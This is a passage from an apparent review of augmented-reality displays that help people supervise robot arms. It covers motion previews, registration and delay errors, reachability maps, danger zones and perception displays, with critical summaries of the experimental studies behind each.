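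A file lets students inspect a plan without a robot or a live connection, which is what the researchers built the system for. But it has a serious drawback for a supervisor, because if the robot replans, the headset keeps showing the old motion until someone exports the new one. Rosen and colleagues instead sent each new plan to a HoloLens over the network as MoveIt published it, so the preview could change with the plan.

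### Registration, delay and field of view

The drawing software also has to put the virtual arm in the right place. It knows every point of the motion relative to the robot's base, but the headset measures positions from an origin of its own. To convert a point **p** from one system to the other, the software rotates it and shifts it:

**p**(headset) = *R* **p**(robot) + **t**

In Rosen and colleagues' system, the wearer set the rotation *R* and the shift **t** manually. The headset drew a life-size virtual robot, which the wearer grabbed with hand gestures and moved until it coincided with the real one. The headset could instead align the two automatically by using its cameras to recognise printed markers, but the researchers preferred the manual method because the headset had tracking problems, for example around shiny surfaces.

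If the wearer places the virtual robot 2 cm too far left, every graphic, including the path, appears 2 cm too far left. A rotation error displaces graphics more the farther they are from the base. If the wearer leaves the virtual robot misaligned by 2°, the path is almost exact near the base but 3 cm off at full reach, where the trays and boxes are.

The alignment can also deteriorate, because a headset locates itself by comparing what its cameras see with a map of the room, and small errors accumulate. Rosen and colleagues saw the graphics drift by several centimetres over a long period of use. This drift is dangerous for a supervisor because the path still looks steady and precise. One safeguard is to keep drawing a virtual arm over the real arm in its current pose. If the two no longer line up, the wearer knows that the previewed motion is out of place too.

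Delay causes a different kind of displacement, which appears when the wearer turns their head. If the headset learns of the turn late, it draws the graphics where they belonged a moment ago. For a wearer turning at an angular speed *ω*, with a delay *τ* and an object at distance *d*, the displacement is roughly

error ≈ *d* · *ω* · *τ*

with *ω* in radians per second. A supervisor who stands 3 m from the arm and turns at 60° per second would see the path slip by about 6 cm with a delay of 20 milliseconds, and by about 31 cm with a delay of 100.

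*SHARE* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats 20 milliseconds as the limit for delay, because people reliably notice the slip beyond it. Keeping to the limit is hard when a headset and a robot build a map of the room together, since a nearby computer has to combine their data. Earlier systems that did this had delays of 100 to 500 milliseconds. SHARE gives the headset's data priority over the robot's and skips map updates that add little. In a trial with a Quest 3 and a small wheeled robot, the headset's average tracking delay was 13.22 milliseconds, 43.3 per cent lower than with the system SHARE builds on, and tracking stayed accurate to within 2 cm. The 13.22 milliseconds cover only the calculation of position, and the camera and screen add further delay.

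Twenty people then controlled the robot through the headset. They rated its responsiveness and predictability higher with SHARE than with the alternatives, and 65 per cent preferred SHARE. These ratings measure comfort, and participants did not have to judge whether a path was clear. Slip from head movement may matter less for that judgement, because it disappears when a supervisor holds still to study a preview.

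Du and colleagues also cite research in which people tolerated delays of 750 milliseconds to a second before a robot responded, much as they tolerate pauses in conversation. That tolerance is a poor guide to the acceptable delay for a stop command, because the bench arm, moving at half a metre per second, travels 37.5 cm in 750 milliseconds.

A headset can draw a planned path in only part of the wearer's view. In the first HoloLens, which both Rosen and colleagues and Walker and colleagues used, this area is a central window about 30° wide. At a distance of 1.5 m, the window is about 80 cm across, less than half the width that the bench arm can sweep. During a wide motion, the wearer sees either the start or the end and has to turn their head to see the rest. Stepping back fits more of the path into the window but makes small gaps between the arm and a box harder to see.

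Headsets can also give conflicting depth cues. People judge which of two things is nearer by seeing which one hides the other. A headset without a model of the real objects in the workspace draws the robot's path over all of them, even where the path runs behind one. The slightly different images for the two eyes then indicate that the path is further away than the object, while the overlap suggests that it is closer. If the headset has scanned the objects, it can leave out the hidden part of the path, but the supervisor then has to walk round to see it. Sometimes the display is meant to show things through obstacles. In one use of ARviz, the wearer saw a wheeled robot and its arrow through the wall at a corridor junction before the robot came into view.

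These errors limit what a supervisor can decide from a preview. A drift of 3 cm does not matter if the plan leaves 20 cm between the elbow and a box, but if it leaves only 2 cm, the supervisor cannot tell from the preview whether the arm will hit the box. The software could draw the arm a few centimetres thicker to allow for the error, but some safe motions would then look like collisions.

### Judging whether the arm will hit something

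In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can use a headset to identify motions that would cause a collision. The 2019 article reports the same experiment with some corrections. Thirty-two people, aged 20 to 55, judged whether a Baxter robot's arm would hit any of the blocks on a table. Each person saw the same 14 recorded motions under three conditions, in a random order each time. Half the motions ended in a collision, but the participants did not know this proportion. The researchers arranged the blocks so that some hid others from any one viewpoint.

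In the headset condition, participants saw the row of translucent arms over the real table and could walk around it. In the monitor condition, they saw the same row of arms on a screen, with the table and blocks drawn as a point cloud from a depth camera, and used a mouse and keyboard to change the view. In both conditions, the real arm stayed still and the picture remained until participants pressed a button to give their answer. The third condition had no picture of the plan. The real arm carried out the motion, and participants pressed a stop button if they thought it would hit a block.

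| Average result | Headset | Monitor | Moving arm and stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of motions judged correctly | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Time to answer | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | not comparable |
| Workload (lower is better) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 37.9 | 28.3 | 38.9 |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

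In the 2017 paper, sensitivity in the stop-button condition was 0.82. The headset was significantly better than both alternatives on accuracy and *d'*. The higher *d'* means that people were not merely objecting more often. The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm on either measure, so showing the plan clearly helped only when it appeared among the real blocks.

The 2017 paper also reported that the headset cut the time to answer by 62 per cent. Its own averages, 19.39 seconds with the monitor and 11.95 seconds with the headset, give a cut of 38 per cent, which is the figure in the 2019 article. The larger figure comes from dividing the difference by the headset time, and means that the monitor took 62 per cent longer. The 15 per cent improvement in accuracy given in the 2019 article is also relative. It amounts to ten percentage points, or between one and two more correct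 answers out of 14.

The comparison with the stop button is the weakest part of the experiment because every participant did that condition first. By the time they used the headset or the monitor, they had already watched the arm make the same 14 motions and had presumably seen how some of them ended. Some of the later improvement could therefore be due to practice. Rosen and colleagues checked for an effect of order and found none, but they compared people who used the headset second with people who used it third. Both groups had started with the stop button, so the check could not detect what people learned from it.

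The task was also different. Someone watching a moving arm has to decide before it arrives, after seeing only the first part of the motion, while someone studying a preview can see the whole motion and take as long as they like. The researchers called it a less direct comparison. It still reflects a real choice, because a supervisor without a preview can only watch the arm.

The comparison between the headset and the monitor is fairer because the researchers alternated their order. But the conditions differed in more than the display, since headset wearers saw the real blocks while monitor users saw a camera's rough reconstruction of them, and many people found the mouse controls awkward. A sharper model of the table or better controls might have narrowed the gap between the two. Participants also noticed that the graphics did not always line up with the robot, so better alignment might have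 widened the gap.

People's opinions of the three conditions did not match their performance. They rated both the stop button and the headset far more usable than the monitor. The stop button scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the headset, even though people made the most mistakes with it. All 32 said they enjoyed the headset most, and 30 preferred it for the task. A researcher who relied on the usability scores would have concluded that a supervisor needs no preview.

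This experiment measured a supervisor's judgement, the third of the five conditions for better oversight, and the result was good, though people using the headset still misjudged about one motion in four. Each person judged only seven colliding motions per condition, so a single answer changed their hit rate by 14 percentage points and individual scores were imprecise. Half the motions were dangerous, a far higher share than a supervisor would normally see, and mistakes had no consequences.

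Participants also had no other tasks, and in the headset condition they never had to stop a moving robot. They averaged nearly 12 seconds per motion, which would be acceptable if the bench arm waited for approval each time. If the arm moved without waiting and the supervisor checked the preview during the motion, it would often reach the tray before the supervisor had decided.

A more recent study reached a similar conclusion with simpler equipment. Researchers at Bowling Green State University and New York University used a smartphone to show people a robot's goal, planned route and safety zones. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports that people became significantly better at anticipating the robot's actions and spotting hazards. Supervisors need similar skills, although the study used a mobile robot rather than a robot arm.

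### Keeping out of the robot's way

Other experiments on motion displays cast people as the worker at the bench, who has a job to do and wants to avoid the robot. Walker and colleagues had 60 people string beads at several workstations while a drone visited the same stations. Wei's (2019) slides about the study, *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, describe the task. Participants had eight minutes to make as many strings as they could. If the drone came to their station, they had to move at least 2 m away and wait for it to leave. Anyone who could tell where the drone was going next could choose a different station and keep working.

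The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group saw the NavPoints and another saw the arrow. A third saw Gaze, which made the drone look like a large flying eye that looked towards its next destination. A fourth saw Utilities, which combined a small map in the corner of the view, showing the drone's position relative to the wearer, with pointers towards the drone when it was out of sight. The last group wore the headset without graphics. For all five groups, the drone turned to face the way it was flying, so even people without graphics had a clue to its direction.

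Szafir (2019), one of the researchers, later reported in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* that people lost significantly less time to interruptions with NavPoints, the arrow or Gaze than with no graphics. The map, the only one of the four designs that showed where the drone was but not where it was going, did not help significantly. Each group with graphics rated how useful its design was for understanding the drone's movements, and the average ratings were 6.96 for NavPoints, 6.67 for the arrow, 5.83 for Gaze and 4.21 for the map. Only people with NavPoints rated the drone's intentions as significantly clearer than people with no graphics did. Gaze unsettled at least one participant, who told the researchers that "giant floating eyeballs bring killer robots to mind".

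These results concern a coworker's convenience. Participants lost less time, which means they predicted the drone's movements well enough to plan around them, and a supervisor needs that skill too. But participants only had to give way to the drone, which made no mistakes they had to notice, so the experiment could not show whether NavPoints would help someone spot a flight path through a shelf. Szafir told IEEE Spectrum that the findings should carry over to other robots but that this needed further work. An arm is a demanding case, because the path of its tool does not show how the rest of the arm moves, whereas the path of a drone's centre describes nearly all of its motion.

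ARviz provides similar evidence for a wheeled robot. People who shared a workspace with the robot rated collision risk at 2.3 with the graphics and 4.1 without, and rated their work efficiency at 5.6 with them and 4.4 without. The lower risk rating means that people felt safer, but their actual safety would depend on how close they came to the robot. A display that made people feel safe while it was 5 cm out of place would do harm.

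*Mind the ARm* (Gruenefeld, Prädel and colleagues, 2020) compares three displays of a robot arm's upcoming motion. Industrial arms often shut down when a sensor detects a collision, which interrupts production, and the researchers wanted people to step aside in time to prevent this. Participants did a small mental task in a space they shared with the arm while seeing one of the displays. Path drew the motion as lines, Preview drew a virtual copy of the arm, and Volume marked the region around the robot with a simple translucent shape.

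Volume performed best. Participants turned their heads least with Volume, and significantly further with Path and Preview, to work out what the arm would do. They also felt safest with Volume and let the arm come closer before they left, without causing shutdowns. The smaller head movements may be because a large shape is easy to notice even when part of it lies outside the headset's field of view.

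That is a good outcome for a coworker, who only has to know when to leave. Letting the arm come closer gives the coworker more time to work, but leaves a smaller margin if the display is late or misplaced. A supervisor who has to decide whether the elbow will clear a box needs to see the shape of the arm, which a simple volume hides, so the best display for one role may be a poor one for the other. Rosen and colleagues' participants had to make that kind of decision and were shown copies of the whole arm, but the experiment did not compare the copies with a volume.

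Opinions also depend on the task. In *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, Schreiter, Tan and colleagues had six people watch a robot arm bring a mock ultrasound probe down to a table in short, straight movements. The participants preferred arrows because they most wanted to know the direction of movement. They complained that virtual copies of the probe and a continuous ribbon along its path hid the real scene. Half saw no need for a display of how far the movement had progressed. The study collected only ratings and rankings from people without clinical training, so it gives an early indication of what users like near a patient. It did not test whether anyone would notice the probe heading for the wrong place.

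## Showing what a robot can reach

A preview shows a motion that the planner has already found. A supervisor may first need to know which motions are possible, for example when deciding where to place the tray. Reachability is whether the robot can bring its tool to a given point, in a given orientation, without a collision. Many displays check only some of these conditions, so the robot may be unable to reach a point that looks reachable in a headset.

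### In range but out of reach

A simplified bench arm shows what each part of the definition adds. Suppose the arm has two links, 0.50 m and 0.35 m long, and moves only in a horizontal plane just above the bench. With the arm straight, the tool is 0.85 m from the base. With the second link folded back along the first, it is 0.15 m away. If the elbow bends by an angle *θ* from straight, the distance *r* from the base to the tool follows from

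*r*² = 0.50² + 0.35² + 2 · 0.50 · 0.35 · cos *θ*

As *θ* goes from 0 to 180°, *r* falls continuously from 0.85 m to 0.15 m, so the reachable points form a ring around the base.

A point 0.70 m straight ahead of the base is in range. The formula gives an elbow bend of about 70°, which can be to the left or to the right. In both postures, the second link arrives at about 42° to the straight-ahead direction, from one side or the other. If the part has to slide into a slot that runs straight away from the base, neither posture gives the needed orientation. A real arm has extra joints for turning the tool, but they don't provide every orientation at every point. *RM4D* (Rudorfer, 2024) gives the usual terms: the reachable workspace contains the points that the tool can reach in at least one orientation, and the dexterous workspace contains only those it can reach in all of them.

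Now suppose the orientation doesn't matter, but the worker puts down a box 24 cm wide and 10 cm deep. The box is centred on the line from the base to the point, and its far side is 5 cm short of the point. In either posture, the second link would have to pass through the box. The arm can no longer reach the point, even though the point is clear and still 0.70 m away.

Some tasks, such as welding a seam, also need the tool to follow a path without a break. Suppose the seam is an arc 0.70 m from the base, and boxes leave room for the elbow only on the left at the start and only on the right at the end. The arm may be able to reach every point on the arc but not weld it in one pass, because it has to straighten or fold up completely to move its elbow from one side to the other. That takes the tool off the seam, to 0.85 m or 0.15 m from the base.

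The simplest display of reach is a sphere around the robot. *Using Mobile AR for Rapid Feasibility Analysis for Deployment of Robots* (Zielinski, Tadeja and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app that includes one to help people work out whether a robot arm would suit their workplace. The sphere tests only range, and the researchers call it "a gross approximation", meant only as a first guide to size and placement. Makhal and Goins (2017), in *Reuleaux*, warn that non-experts may picture a robot's workspace as a sphere in which the tool can move freely, and this display could reinforce that misunderstanding.

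*EVE* (2024) describes a phone and tablet app for training robots. When the user's hand leaves the virtual arm's range, the app's buttons turn red and stop working. This cue also ignores obstacles, but the app blocks out-of-range commands even if the user doesn't notice the red buttons.

### Maps of the whole workspace

A reachability map gives more detail than a sphere. Zacharias, Borst and Hirzinger (2007) showed in *Capturing robot workspace structure* that an arm can reach different parts of its workspace from different directions, and proposed a way to record and draw these directions. Makhal and Goins based their open-source program, Reuleaux, on a similar method.

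1. The program divides the space around the robot into cubes. In the published tests, the cubes were 8 cm wide and the map extended 1 m from the robot.
2. It fits a sphere inside each cube and spreads points evenly over the sphere's surface. Each point stands for one way of approaching the centre, with the tool pointing inwards from there.
3. For each approach, it uses inverse kinematics to look for joint angles that put the tool in that pose, and rejects any that make the robot collide with itself.
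4. It gives the cube a score, *D* = *R* / *N* × 100, where *N* is the number of approaches tried and *R* is the number that worked.
5. It colours the sphere by its score, from red for the lowest through yellow, green and sky blue to blue for the highest.

If 40 of 50 approaches to a cube work, its score is 80, but the score does not show which 40. A cube with a score of 50 might be open to every approach from above and none from below, and a supervisor who needed to bring a part up from underneath could not tell this from the colour. The map stores the individual approaches, so a display could show only the cubes that the tool can enter from a chosen direction.

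A map can also keep the directions by drawing them as shapes. Zacharias, Borst and Hirzinger do this in *The Capability Map*, using a bottle as an example. Near the outer edge of the workspace, the arm can approach the bottle only from a limited range of directions, which the map draws as a cone. In the middle, the arm has many more ways to approach, so the map mostly uses cylinders. Papers use the terms differently. *Reachability and Dexterity*, by Porges, Lampariello and colleagues, calls a map a capability map once it includes a measure of how freely the arm can work in each region.

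Reachability maps take a long time to compute. Reuleaux took 124 to 160 minutes for each of three arms, and Makhal and Goins's version of the older method took 405 to 542 minutes. The delay matters little if the map covers only the robot, because the software can compute it once and reuse it anywhere. But such a map leaves out surrounding objects, such as boxes. Makhal and Goins used theirs to choose where a real mobile robot should stand to reach three objects. In one of the four trials, the robot reached only one object because the map had left out obstacles that the arm had to avoid.

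A reachability map can also be wrong when the room has no obstacles. In tests, RM4D and an older type of map, simplified to ignore the tool's rotation about its own axis, both correctly marked about 99 per cent of the poses that the arm could reach, but they also marked some unreachable poses as reachable. The older map made more of these errors, which Rudorfer tentatively attributes to its coarser division of the tool's directions. Rudorfer calculated that the full version of the older map, with 5 cm cubes, 200 approach directions and 12 rotations of the tool about its own axis, has about 114 million cells. RM4D needs 1.7 million because it assumes that the base and the last joint can turn full circle, so many poses count as equivalent.

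### Marks around a workpiece

A map of the whole workspace would fill a supervisor's view with coloured spheres, most of them far from the workpiece. Slides from ROSCon (2019), a conference for ROS users, criticise Reuleaux for not focusing on the workpiece and present REACH, a tool that starts from the surface the robot has to work on. One example in the slides is a paint-stripping robot that must reach about 90 per cent of the surface of a mid-size airliner.

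*ReachVox* applies the same idea in virtual reality. A remote operator turns and lifts an engine hanging from a crane until a robot arm can reach a set of weld points on it. The software prepares the marks for each position of the engine in advance.

1. It divides the scene into cubes and keeps only those close to the engine.
2. It moves a virtual arm through a sweep of postures, changing the joints in fixed steps. From the base outwards, the steps are 30, 20, 12, 10 and 8 degrees. The sixth joint, which spins the tool about its own axis, stays still.
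3. It checks each posture for overlaps between the arm and the scene, and between one part of the arm and another.
4. If the tool lies in one of the cubes and nothing overlaps, it marks that cube green. A cube stays red unless some posture in the sweep turns it green.
5. The headset draws the marks as small translucent spheres around the engine.

The engine could be set at nine rotations and four heights, for a total of 36 positions. The software tested 2.6 million postures for each position, which took about 25 seconds per position, or 15 minutes for all 36.

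The researchers had considered showing translucent copies of the arm instead, but dropped them after they cluttered the view in the pilot study. The main experiment therefore compared showing the marks with showing no added graphics. Twenty people, mostly beginners with robots, did eight tasks in each condition. The weld points were easy to reach in half the tasks and harder in the rest, for example inside a cavity. In both conditions, participants could drag the virtual arm to a point to see whether it collided with the engine. When they thought the arm could reach every weld point, they pressed a button to confirm, and they had up to eight attempts.

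| Average per task | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 50.1 s | 62.0 s |
| Attempts | 1.48 | 2.51 |
| Changes to the engine's rotation or height | 9.4 | 11.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and all 20 participants preferred the marks. The marks reduced changes most in the hard tasks, where people made 3.6 fewer on average. Six people never moved the arm with the marks, compared with one without them.

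The researchers acknowledge that a display could be expected to beat no display. The baseline was also awkward, since seven people found the arm difficult to operate. More surprisingly, people with the marks still needed 1.48 attempts per task, which means they confirmed roughly one wrong position for every two tasks even though the marks showed them the answer. Two people found the marks confusing at first, and others may not have checked every weld point. One participant warned that the extra confidence "could lead to carelessness".

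These results concern a supervisor's planning, since participants arranged a workspace for a robot that stayed still unless they moved it. A good arrangement should prevent some later failures, but the experiment did not test whether the marks would help anyone notice that a robot was about to make a mistake.

### What a green or red mark proves

A green mark in ReachVox means that the software found at least one posture with the tool in that cube and no collision. The tool may be at a useless angle, because the sweep accepts any direction of approach. The sweep also ignores the tool's rotation, which is harmless for a round welding tip but not for a two-fingered gripper, which has to line up with the part it picks up. The arm may also have no route to the posture, for example if it would fit inside a cavity but has no way of getting in.

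A red mark means only that the sweep found no suitable posture, and a sweep can miss one. Suppose the software rotates the two-link arm's base in steps of 30° and its elbow in steps of 20°, starting with the arm straight ahead. On an empty bench, none of these postures brings the tool closer than about 4.6 cm to the point 0.70 m ahead of the base. A 5 cm cube centred on that point would stay red, although the arm can reach the point easily. ReachVox sweeps five joints and tests far more postures, so its gaps are smaller, but it could still miss the only posture that fits through a narrow opening if that posture falls between two steps.

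If a mark is red when it should be green, the supervisor may turn the engine unnecessarily or give up on a task that the robot could do. If the mark is wrongly green, the supervisor may approve an arrangement that fails. A planner that checks for collisions should detect that failure before the arm moves, so the usual result is a delay.

A robot may be unable to weld a continuous seam even if every mark along it is green, because the software tests each cube separately. The arm may reach two neighbouring green cubes in very different postures, like the left and right elbow positions on the arc. *ReachVox* leaves this problem open but suggests also showing how far the joints have to turn between neighbouring points, which would reveal a sudden change of posture.

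Zacharias and colleagues used their map to find places where a robot could stand and move its hand along a whole path, such as the arc of a door handle as a closet opens. Their software turned the arc into a sequence of poses, searched the map for places where the whole sequence fitted, and then validated each candidate.

Another approach is to test a motion while a person makes it. *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) describes a handheld gripper for recording demonstrations that a robot will later learn from. A Quest 3 headset draws a virtual arm whose gripper follows the user's hand, so the user can see when the arm falls behind. Five people each moved a box ten times with the virtual arm displayed and ten times without it. Recordings that broke a limit on the robot's joint angles fell from 16 of 50 without the arm to 3 of 50 with it, and those that broke a speed limit fell from 29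 to 11.

The virtual arm may not explain all of the improvement. Users who had it also lined up the gripper with it before each recording, which gave them a more consistent starting position, and they moved more slowly. *ARCap* (2024) also found that feedback helped, in a larger group. Twenty people recorded demonstrations with visual and touch feedback and with an earlier system that had none, and the feedback frequently prevented failures caused by collisions or the arm's limits. In both studies people were correcting their own movements, which is easier to do in time than correcting a robot's.

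All these checks depend on the model of the surroundings. The ReachVox experiment took place in a virtual scene, so the software had the exact shape of the engine. With Zielinski and colleagues' app, users have to supply the model themselves by scanning the workplace with a phone. They then place a virtual robot there and mark the areas that it must reach. A planner searches for a collision-free path to those areas, which is a stricter test than checking separate postures.

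Twenty-two non-experts used the app for two tasks, moving parts on a table and loading a machine, and took about seven minutes for each. Three experts scored the results from 0 (useless) to 2 (usable), and the averages were 1.68 for the table and 1.34 for the machine. Several people had not scanned the top of the machine, so the planner found paths that went through it. Others had left stray points inside the machine, so the planner found no path even though the space was empty. On the table, traces of a box the worker had already removed could have the same effect.

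Computing time limits the use of the marks in a changing workspace. ReachVox could respond at once because the software had already computed the marks for all 36 positions. At 25 seconds per position, computing them live would have added almost four minutes to an average task with 9.4 changes, far more than the 12 seconds the marks saved. The researchers expect the calculations to be much faster if they run in parallel or cover only an area the user selects. Until the calculations are faster, the marks suit a workspace with a few known arrangements better than a bench where a worker moves boxes around.

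### Reach as a danger zone

People near a robot need to know where it could hit them, and a picture of its reach can seem to show this. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) mentions work by Ostanin and colleagues that used AR to draw an arm's reachable workspace to warn people of unsafe places. The worker wants to stay out of the same space where the supervisor wants the tray.

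A map of where the tool can go is a poor guide to where the robot could hit someone. The tool of the two-link arm can't come within 0.15 m of the base, but the first link always passes through that area. If the arm carries a part that sticks out 10 cm beyond the tool, the danger extends to 0.95 m. The point behind the box is also out of the tool's reach, but a hand resting there would be at risk as soon as someone took the box away. When placing a tray, the more serious error is to mark an unreachable point as reachable, whereas for a danger zone it is to leave out a place that the robot could hit.

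A zone that covered everything the arm could ever reach would keep the worker away from most of the bench, even while the arm was busy at the far end. Hietanen, Latokartano and colleagues (2019), in *AR-based interaction for safe human-robot collaborative manufacturing*, used a zone that moves with the arm. A depth camera on the ceiling measures the workspace. The software takes a set of points that cover the arm's extremities, draws a circle of radius *ω* around each in the camera's picture, and wraps the circles in a single outline, *M*(*ω*). This is the robot zone. The danger zone is a strip of width Δ*ω* around it:

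danger zone = *M*(*ω* + Δ*ω*) minus *M*(*ω*)

Everything outside the strip is the human zone. If the camera detects a change inside the strip, such as a hand, the robot halts. The software enlarges both outlines to cover any known object the arm is carrying. A person can leave a new object in the human zone without stopping the robot, but has to confirm the change if the danger zone later reaches the object. The software computes the danger zone from the robot's position rather than having the user place a barrier.

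Twenty students used the system to assemble part of a diesel engine with a robot arm. In one condition, a projector drew the danger zone and control buttons on the work surface. In another, a HoloLens drew the zone as a translucent red fence. In the baseline, participants had to stay 4 m away whenever the robot moved and hold down a switch to keep it running. With either display, the task took 21 to 24 per cent less time than in the baseline, and the robot spent 57 to 64 per cent less time idle. The difference between the displays was marginal.

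These savings can't all be attributed to the graphics. Participants with a display could work beside the moving robot, which held a 4.3 kg shaft while they guided it into place. In the baseline, participants had to keep away from the robot and fit the shaft by hand. The experiment had no condition in which people shared the workspace without seeing the zone, so the effect of the display itself is unknown.

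The displays differed more clearly in participants' opinions. On two questions about safety, scored from 1 to 5, the projector averaged 4.7 and 4.6, the HoloLens 3.7 and 3.9, and the baseline 4.6 and 3.6. People complained that the headset was heavy, its narrow view made them turn their heads a lot, and its graphics seemed closer than they were. The projector can't show height, but this did not matter here because the zone was a flat outline. The HoloLens fence was the same outline raised to a fixed height, so it added no information about the arm.

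Even the fence's colour could mislead someone who had used other displays. Red meant "keep out" here, but in ReachVox it means that the software found no safe posture, and in Reuleaux it means that the arm can reach the place from few directions. A worker used to ReachVox might therefore think that the robot can't reach the most dangerous strip of the bench.

The safety scores measure how safe participants felt. The camera monitored the same zone in both display conditions and would have stopped the robot whether or not the participant had seen the outline. Hietanen and colleagues measured times and opinions but not how often participants entered the danger zone, so the headset may have kept them out as well as the projector did, or better. Participants had a stop button, but the experiment did not test whether seeing the zone helped them decide when to press it.

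## Showing what a robot perceives and how sure it is

A headset can display a robot's plan accurately and still mislead the supervisor, because the plan depends on the software's estimate of where objects are. If the camera system locates a part on the bench 4 cm to the left of its true position, the arm will follow the displayed path exactly and close its gripper beside the part. The supervisor is more likely to notice the error if the headset also outlines the part at its estimated position, because the outline will appear beside the real part.

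An estimated position is one of several kinds of internal state that a headset can show.

| Internal state | Possible display at the bench | Problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | An outline round each box in the software's model | A box that is missing from the model or out of place |
| Field of view | The edges of the area the camera covers | A box put down where the camera can't see it |
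| Confidence | A percentage beside each outline | An estimate that needs checking |
| Control mode | "Waiting for approval" above the arm | An arm that has only paused and may start again |

A box without an outline may be outside the camera's view, hidden behind another box, or in plain view but missed by the software. Drawing the camera's field of view helps the supervisor tell the first case from the other two. A learned policy may not keep a list of objects that the display could outline. Any reasoning it writes out is a poor substitute, because it may not match how the robot moves.

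Outlines also have a problem that paths don't. When an outline sits beside the real box, either the robot's estimate or the headset's registration could be at fault:

visible gap = error in the robot's estimate + error in registration

An error in the robot's estimate of an object's position can cancel out an error in the headset's alignment. If the software places a box 3 cm too far left and the headset shifts its graphics 3 cm to the right, the outline fits the real box but the arm still misses. Drawing a virtual arm over the real one helps separate the errors, because the virtual arm's position comes from the joint sensors, not the camera. If the virtual arm fits the real arm but the outline doesn't fit the box, the robot's estimate of the box's position is probably wrong.

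### Handing a cube to a robot that misjudges its position

Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, tested such a display with a robot that made mistakes. Sixteen people held out an 8 cm cube for a robot arm to take. A camera on the arm read markers on the cube to estimate its position and orientation, and the software chose one of 48 possible grasps. A HoloLens 2 drew a wireframe cube at the estimated position, with a translucent gripper in the pose of the planned grasp. Once the participant gave a voice command, the software stopped updating the grasp and the arm moved to it in a straight line, even if the cube had moved.

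In half the conditions, the researchers shifted the estimated position sideways by an average of 10 cm and rotated it by about 10° around each axis. The shift was larger than the cube, so the participant had to move the cube to where the gripper was going. Participants wore the headset throughout, with and without the graphics, and repeated each condition until they had completed three handovers. That gave 48 successes per condition, plus these failures:

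| Failed handovers | Without graphics | With graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Normal estimate | 4 | 4 |
| Estimate shifted by about 10 cm | 10 | 4 |

With the graphics, people tended to move the cube quickly to the final grasp position and hold it still. Without them, they kept adjusting their hand as the arm approached.

With the shifted estimate, participants failed in 10 of 58 attempts without the graphics (17 per cent) and 4 of 52 with them (8 per cent). These counts are small enough that a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five even if the graphics made no difference, and more often if a few people caused most of the failures. Newbury and colleagues gave no significance test for the counts.

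The trials with the shifted estimate always came second, because the researchers wanted people's opinions of the display before the robot began making larger errors. They varied whether people started with or without the graphics, so that order should not have favoured either condition. But everyone had practised with a normal estimate first, so the experiment can't show how people would cope with a large error the first time they used the robot.

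Even so, this is some of the more direct evidence that a display can help people compensate for a robot's mistake. The robot acted on a wrong estimate, people had to respond while the arm was moving, and the researchers recorded whether the gripper held the cube at the end. In Rosen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people using the headset judged a plan while the arm stood still.

The participants were collaborators, however, and they compensated by moving the cube. A supervisor standing a few metres from the bench would have to stop the arm or correct its estimate, and neither was part of the task. The experiment also did not separate the effects of the two graphics. One participant found the virtual gripper the most useful part, and it may have been enough by itself because it showed where to put the cube. If so, participants benefited more from seeing the robot's intent than from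 seeing what it perceived.

Participants also gave higher questionnaire ratings with the display. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that they understood the robot's goals rose from 3.59 to 4.50, and trust rose from 3.06 to 3.94. It is less clear whether people valued the graphics more when the robot was wrong. One statistical test showed no such pattern for any question, while another showed it for fluency and perceived safety. Some people found the graphics distracting when they were slightly misaligned with the cube, even without the added error.

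### What the camera covers

A camera with a horizontal field of view of angle *φ* covers a strip whose width at distance *d* is

*w* = 2 · *d* · tan(*φ* / 2)

At a distance of 60 cm, a 54.4° field of view covers a strip about 62 cm wide. The bench arm can reach 0.85 m to either side, so a fixed camera that close would miss much of its workspace, and the software's model would not include any box the worker put down in the unseen part.

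People tend to overestimate what a robot can see. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, studied this with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a 54.4° horizontal field of view, compared with more than 180° for a person. Forty-one people wearing HoloLens 2 headsets built a toy aeroplane using parts and tools from a table in front of Pepper. They asked for each item they thought the robot could see and said they would fetch the others themselves.

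The researchers tested four displays. The first made Pepper's eye sockets look deeper, so that they seemed to restrict its view, and the second put virtual blocks beside its eyes. The third extended panels from its eyes to the table, and the fourth placed blocks on the table at the edges of the area the robot could see. Every participant tried the first two displays and a condition with no display, then either the panels or the table blocks. Each participant made one judgement per condition.

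| Display | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 9.5 s |
| Panels from eyes to table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11.4 s |

The score without a display is less impressive than it looks, because someone who assumed that Pepper could see everything would have been right about 62 per cent of the time. Two of the four items were always in view, one never was, and one was in view half the time. Wang and colleagues reported overall accuracy but not separate hit and false alarm rates, so readers can't calculate sensitivity from their figures. Their follow-up tests also compared each display with guessing at 50 per cent, not with the condition that had no display. Still, 19 correct answers out of 20 is a strong result for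 the table blocks, which mark the boundary where the items are.

Some people mistook the panels, which were meant to block the robot's view, for beams of light showing what it could see. The HoloLens contributed to the mistake because its transparent lenses can't hide a real object behind a virtual one, so items behind the panels looked highlighted. The four people who answered wrongly with the panels rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.57 for those who were wrong without a display. Four people are too few to establish that the panels cause overconfidence, but a supervisor who misread the panels this way would have little reason to check again.

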